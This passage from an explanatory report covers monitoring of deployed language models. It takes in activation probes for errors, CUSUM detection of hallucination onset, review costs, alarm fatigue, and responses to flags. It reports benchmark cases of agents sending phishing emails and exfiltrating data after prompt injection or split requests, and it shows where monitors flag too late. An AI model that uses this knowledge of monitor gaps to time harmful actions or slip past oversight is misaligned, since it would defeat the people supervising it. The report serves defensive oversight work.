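| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 0.671 | 0.752 | 0.630 |

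The probe performs better only in the two smallest models, even though choosing the best position favours it. The largest difference is 0.101 in the paper's table but 0.157 in its text.

Unlike output confidence, a probe can be used before the model writes anything, but its signal is weak at that point. If the scores followed bell curves, a probe with an AUROC of 0.663, the highest in the last column, would catch about 15% of wrong answers at a 5% false-alarm rate. In two of the seven models, the probe did significantly better before the answer than four tokens into it, but only one of these differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

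Phillips and colleagues got nearly the opposite result on the same benchmark. Their probes also read the prompt before the answer starts, and had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.89. Output confidence was much worse than the probe for three of the four models and slightly better for the fourth, Ministral. Adding output confidence to the probe raised the AUROC by at most 0.013.

The studies used different models and graded answers differently. Phillips and colleagues also trained each probe on about 700 questions, compared with about 400 for Roy and colleagues. Either result could hold for a new model, so an operator should test output confidence before building a probe.

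Roy and colleagues also tried to correct wrong answers by pushing activations along the probe's direction, but this corrected none in any of the seven models. A service that detects a likely error therefore needs another response, such as withholding the answer, looking up the facts or asking a person.

### Accumulating evidence while the model writes

A monitor that reads the answer as it appears can add up evidence from one token to the next. The standard method, called CUSUM (cumulative sum), keeps a running total:

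$$T_n=\max\{T_{n-1}+e_n,\;0\}$$

Here $T_n$ is the total after token $n$, and $e_n$ is the evidence from that token, measured as the logarithm of its likelihood ratio for false text versus faithful text. The total rises when a token looks more like false text, falls when it looks more like faithful text, and never drops below zero. If the total starts at zero and the alarm threshold is 4, five consecutive tokens that each add 0.8 trigger the alarm, but a single token that adds 3 does not.

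In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) tested this on 2,700 answers, 943 of which contained passages that people had marked as unsupported. The detectors used text features and token probabilities, not activations. The table compares them at one false alarm per 100 faithful tokens.

| Detector | Average delay when it catches the passage | Passages caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score for each token | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
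| Nonlinear score for each token | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

A recurrent network updates an internal state at each token, so it also accumulates evidence. But most of the reduction from about 31 tokens to between 11 and 13 comes from a better score for each token rather than from accumulation. Replacing the linear score with a nonlinear one saved 12.9 tokens, accumulation saved another 4.5, and the remaining 1.9 could be due to chance.

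The delays also exclude the passages that each detector missed. When Itkin counted a miss as a delay until the end of the answer, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. Unsupported passages averaged about 11 tokens, so even the fastest detector often flagged a passage after it had ended.

The false-alarm rate would be far too high for human review. A typical answer had about 120 tokens, so one false alarm per 100 tokens means more than one per faithful answer on average. If the alarms were independent, about 70% of faithful answers would contain at least one.

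In theory, a perfect detector could react much faster. Itkin estimates that each token in a false passage supplies about 3.5 nats of evidence. Limiting false alarms to one per 100 tokens requires about 4.6 nats, the natural logarithm of 100, so the minimum delay is about 1.3 tokens. The learned score extracted only 0.78 nats per token. Its values at neighbouring tokens had a 0.94 correlation, so each new token repeated much of the evidence from the last. Itkin suggests that measurements of a model's internal state might better distinguish false passages from other text.

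### What a review costs and saves

The best threshold for human review depends on the costs of a missed case and of a review. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) gives the example of a system that drafts replies to customers and sometimes confuses the people involved. A monitor sends suspicious drafts to a senior employee before the customer sees them. Munigety assumes that a missed error costs $50 and that checking a correct draft costs $0.42, which is 30 seconds at $50 an hour. Two percent of drafts contain an error.

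The test traffic also mixes three types of sentence: 70% resemble the monitor's training data, 15% mention new places and objects, and 15% use a different sentence structure. In a separate test, the monitor's false-alarm rates on these types were 1%, 3% and 4%, so a threshold tuned only on the first type would send reviewers more false alarms than expected.

For 1,000 drafts, with detection rate $D$ and false-alarm rate $F$, the expected cost in dollars is

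$$1000\,\bigl[\,0.02\,(1-D)\times 50+0.98\,F\times 0.42\,\bigr]$$

With no monitor, the cost is $1,000. Munigety calculated the cost at a range of thresholds and found a minimum of $8.96 at an activation of 15, where the monitor caught 99% of the target cases with almost no false alarms. Each percentage point of detection saves $10, and each percentage point of false alarms costs $4.12. Lowering the threshold therefore reduces the total cost as long as it adds fewer than 2.4 points of false alarms for each point of detection.

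Any draft with a likelihood ratio above 0.41 is worth checking. A draft we know nothing about has a ratio of 1, so it is worth checking too. Reviewing every draft would cost about $412 by the same formula and is a fairer baseline than reviewing none.

The formula also leaves out the time spent on correct flags. Including that time would raise the total from about $9 to $17. The formula assumes the reviewer notices every error in a flagged draft. If the reviewer missed one error in ten, the total would rise by $99, more than ten times the reported cost.

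A larger problem is that the monitor does not appear to detect errors. It reads a feature of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, that responds when a particular name has a particular role in the sentence. The tests counted recognising that name as a detection, and the model made no errors on the basic task. The $8.96 figure therefore illustrates the calculation but is not evidence of what a monitor can save.

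### Reviewers' hours and alarm fatigue

If each of the 50,750 daily flags in the base-rate example takes three minutes to review, reviewing them all takes about 2,540 hours. That requires 317 people working eight-hour shifts every day, or about 444 if each works five days a week. If reviewers see only the cases that a second monitor with independent errors also flags, the work falls to 157 hours, or 20 people per day, but they miss another 160 real cases.

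Adding a second independent monitor can make human review worth its cost. At Munigety's prices, a three-minute review costs $2.50. Reviewing the flags from one monitor would cost about $127,000 a day and prevent at most $40,000 of harm. With two monitors, the reviews would cost about $7,800 and prevent up to $32,000 of harm.

An operator can also base the flagging rate on the number of available reviewers. Ten reviewers can handle 1,600 three-minute cases a day, so the monitor can flag at most 0.16% of the million prompts without creating a backlog that grows every day.

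These calculations assume that reviewers stay equally careful, but evidence from medicine makes that doubtful. In a 2006 review of research on computerised prescribing, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96% of drug safety alerts. In 2017, Jessica Ancker and colleagues reported that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during the same patient visit. These figures show how often clinicians dismiss warnings when they get many of them, but they don't measure mistakes, because overriding an irrelevant alert can be the right decision.

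A reviewer who handles 160 flags in a shift would see two or three real cases with one monitor and about 33 with two independent monitors. If reviewers overlook half of the real cases they see, a monitor that detects 80% of real cases leaves the whole system detecting only 40%. An operator could measure the reviewers' miss rate by adding known harmful cases to the queue and counting how many they catch.

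### What reviewers need to see

A reviewer who sees a Mahalanobis distance of 9 knows that the prompt is unusual, but not whether the cause is its language, its formatting, its subject or an attack. Without an explanation, the reviewer has to read the whole prompt and guess what to look for. Anthropic's self-assessment system avoids this problem because its flags come with a written explanation.

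Geometric scores can be partly explained. Ren and colleagues suggest attributing the distance to individual sentences. An operator could also remove one sentence at a time and highlight the one whose removal lowers the score most. Showing the nearest normal prompts beside the flagged one would help the reviewer judge how it differs. A detector based on changes between layers could list the layers with the largest deviations, but that list would mean little to most reviewers.

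The likelihood-ratio rule is also easy to break down, because the logarithms of its factors add up. When two independent monitors flag a prompt, the base rate contributes −6.9 and each flag adds 2.8. The total log-odds are about −1.4, or a 20% chance that the prompt needs review. A reviewer can see which signals caused the flag and how likely the flag is to be wrong.

Language models can also translate activations into text explanations, but reviewers should treat these with caution. Munigety describes research by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues in which the explanations sometimes contained false claims about the prompt. Claims about its general theme were right more often than claims about specific details. A reviewer could use an explanation to decide where to look, then check it against the prompt.

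### Blocking, holding or sampling

A system can respond to a flag by blocking the request, holding it until a person decides, or marking it for possible review later. Blocking is fastest, but it also refuses every harmless prompt flagged by mistake, which in the base-rate example would be 49,950 prompts a day. If the system blocks partway through an answer, the user has already received the earlier tokens. *LEMON* (2026) describes a monitor with this limit, which checks each new token and stops the answer at the first one it rejects.

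Holding a request gives a reviewer time to prevent harm, but it also makes harmless users wait. Holding those 49,950 prompts for ten minutes each would make users wait a total of 8,325 hours a day. Holding requests is impractical for a chat service but more reasonable for email drafts or large payments, where a short delay matters less and a mistake is hard to reverse.

The timing of a flag is especially important for AI agents. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) counts a flag as timely only if it comes after the agent first commits to something harmful and no later than the action that completes the attack. In one example, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would stop an agent that has done nothing wrong, and a flag at message 71 would be too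 late to recover the data.

This window had a median length of ten messages when a user had split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, and only two for prompt injections. An agent can produce two messages in seconds, so a person can intervene only if the system pauses the agent first. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors that read text, not activations. Those that judged the agent's actions had AUROCs of 0.95 for split requests and 0.99 for injections. But for split requests, every monitor did poorly at raising its first flag within the window, so a high AUROC does not mean the alarm will come in time.

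Later review can't prevent the first harm, but it delays nobody and lets the operator choose how many cases to check. Ten reviewers who read 1,600 random prompts a day would find one or two real cases. They would find about 25 if they sampled from one monitor's flags, and about 326 if they sampled from prompts that two independent monitors had both flagged. They should also read some unflagged prompts, since that is the only way to find what the monitors miss. But with one monitor, only about 1 in 4,700 unflagged prompts is a real case, so a sample of 1,000 has about a 19% chance of containing any.

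The cost calculation can also help choose between these responses. Suppose a missed case costs $50, wrongly blocking a user costs $5, and holding a request for review costs $2.50, including the delay. If the reviewer always decides correctly, the cheapest response is to let the request through when the probability of harm is below 5%, hold it between 5% and 50%, and block it above 50%. A flag from one monitor, with a 1.6% probability of harm, would justify only later sampling, while flags from two independent monitors, with a 20% probability, would justify holding the request. If a missed case costs $5,000, holding becomes worthwhile at 0.05%, so a flag from one monitor would justify it.
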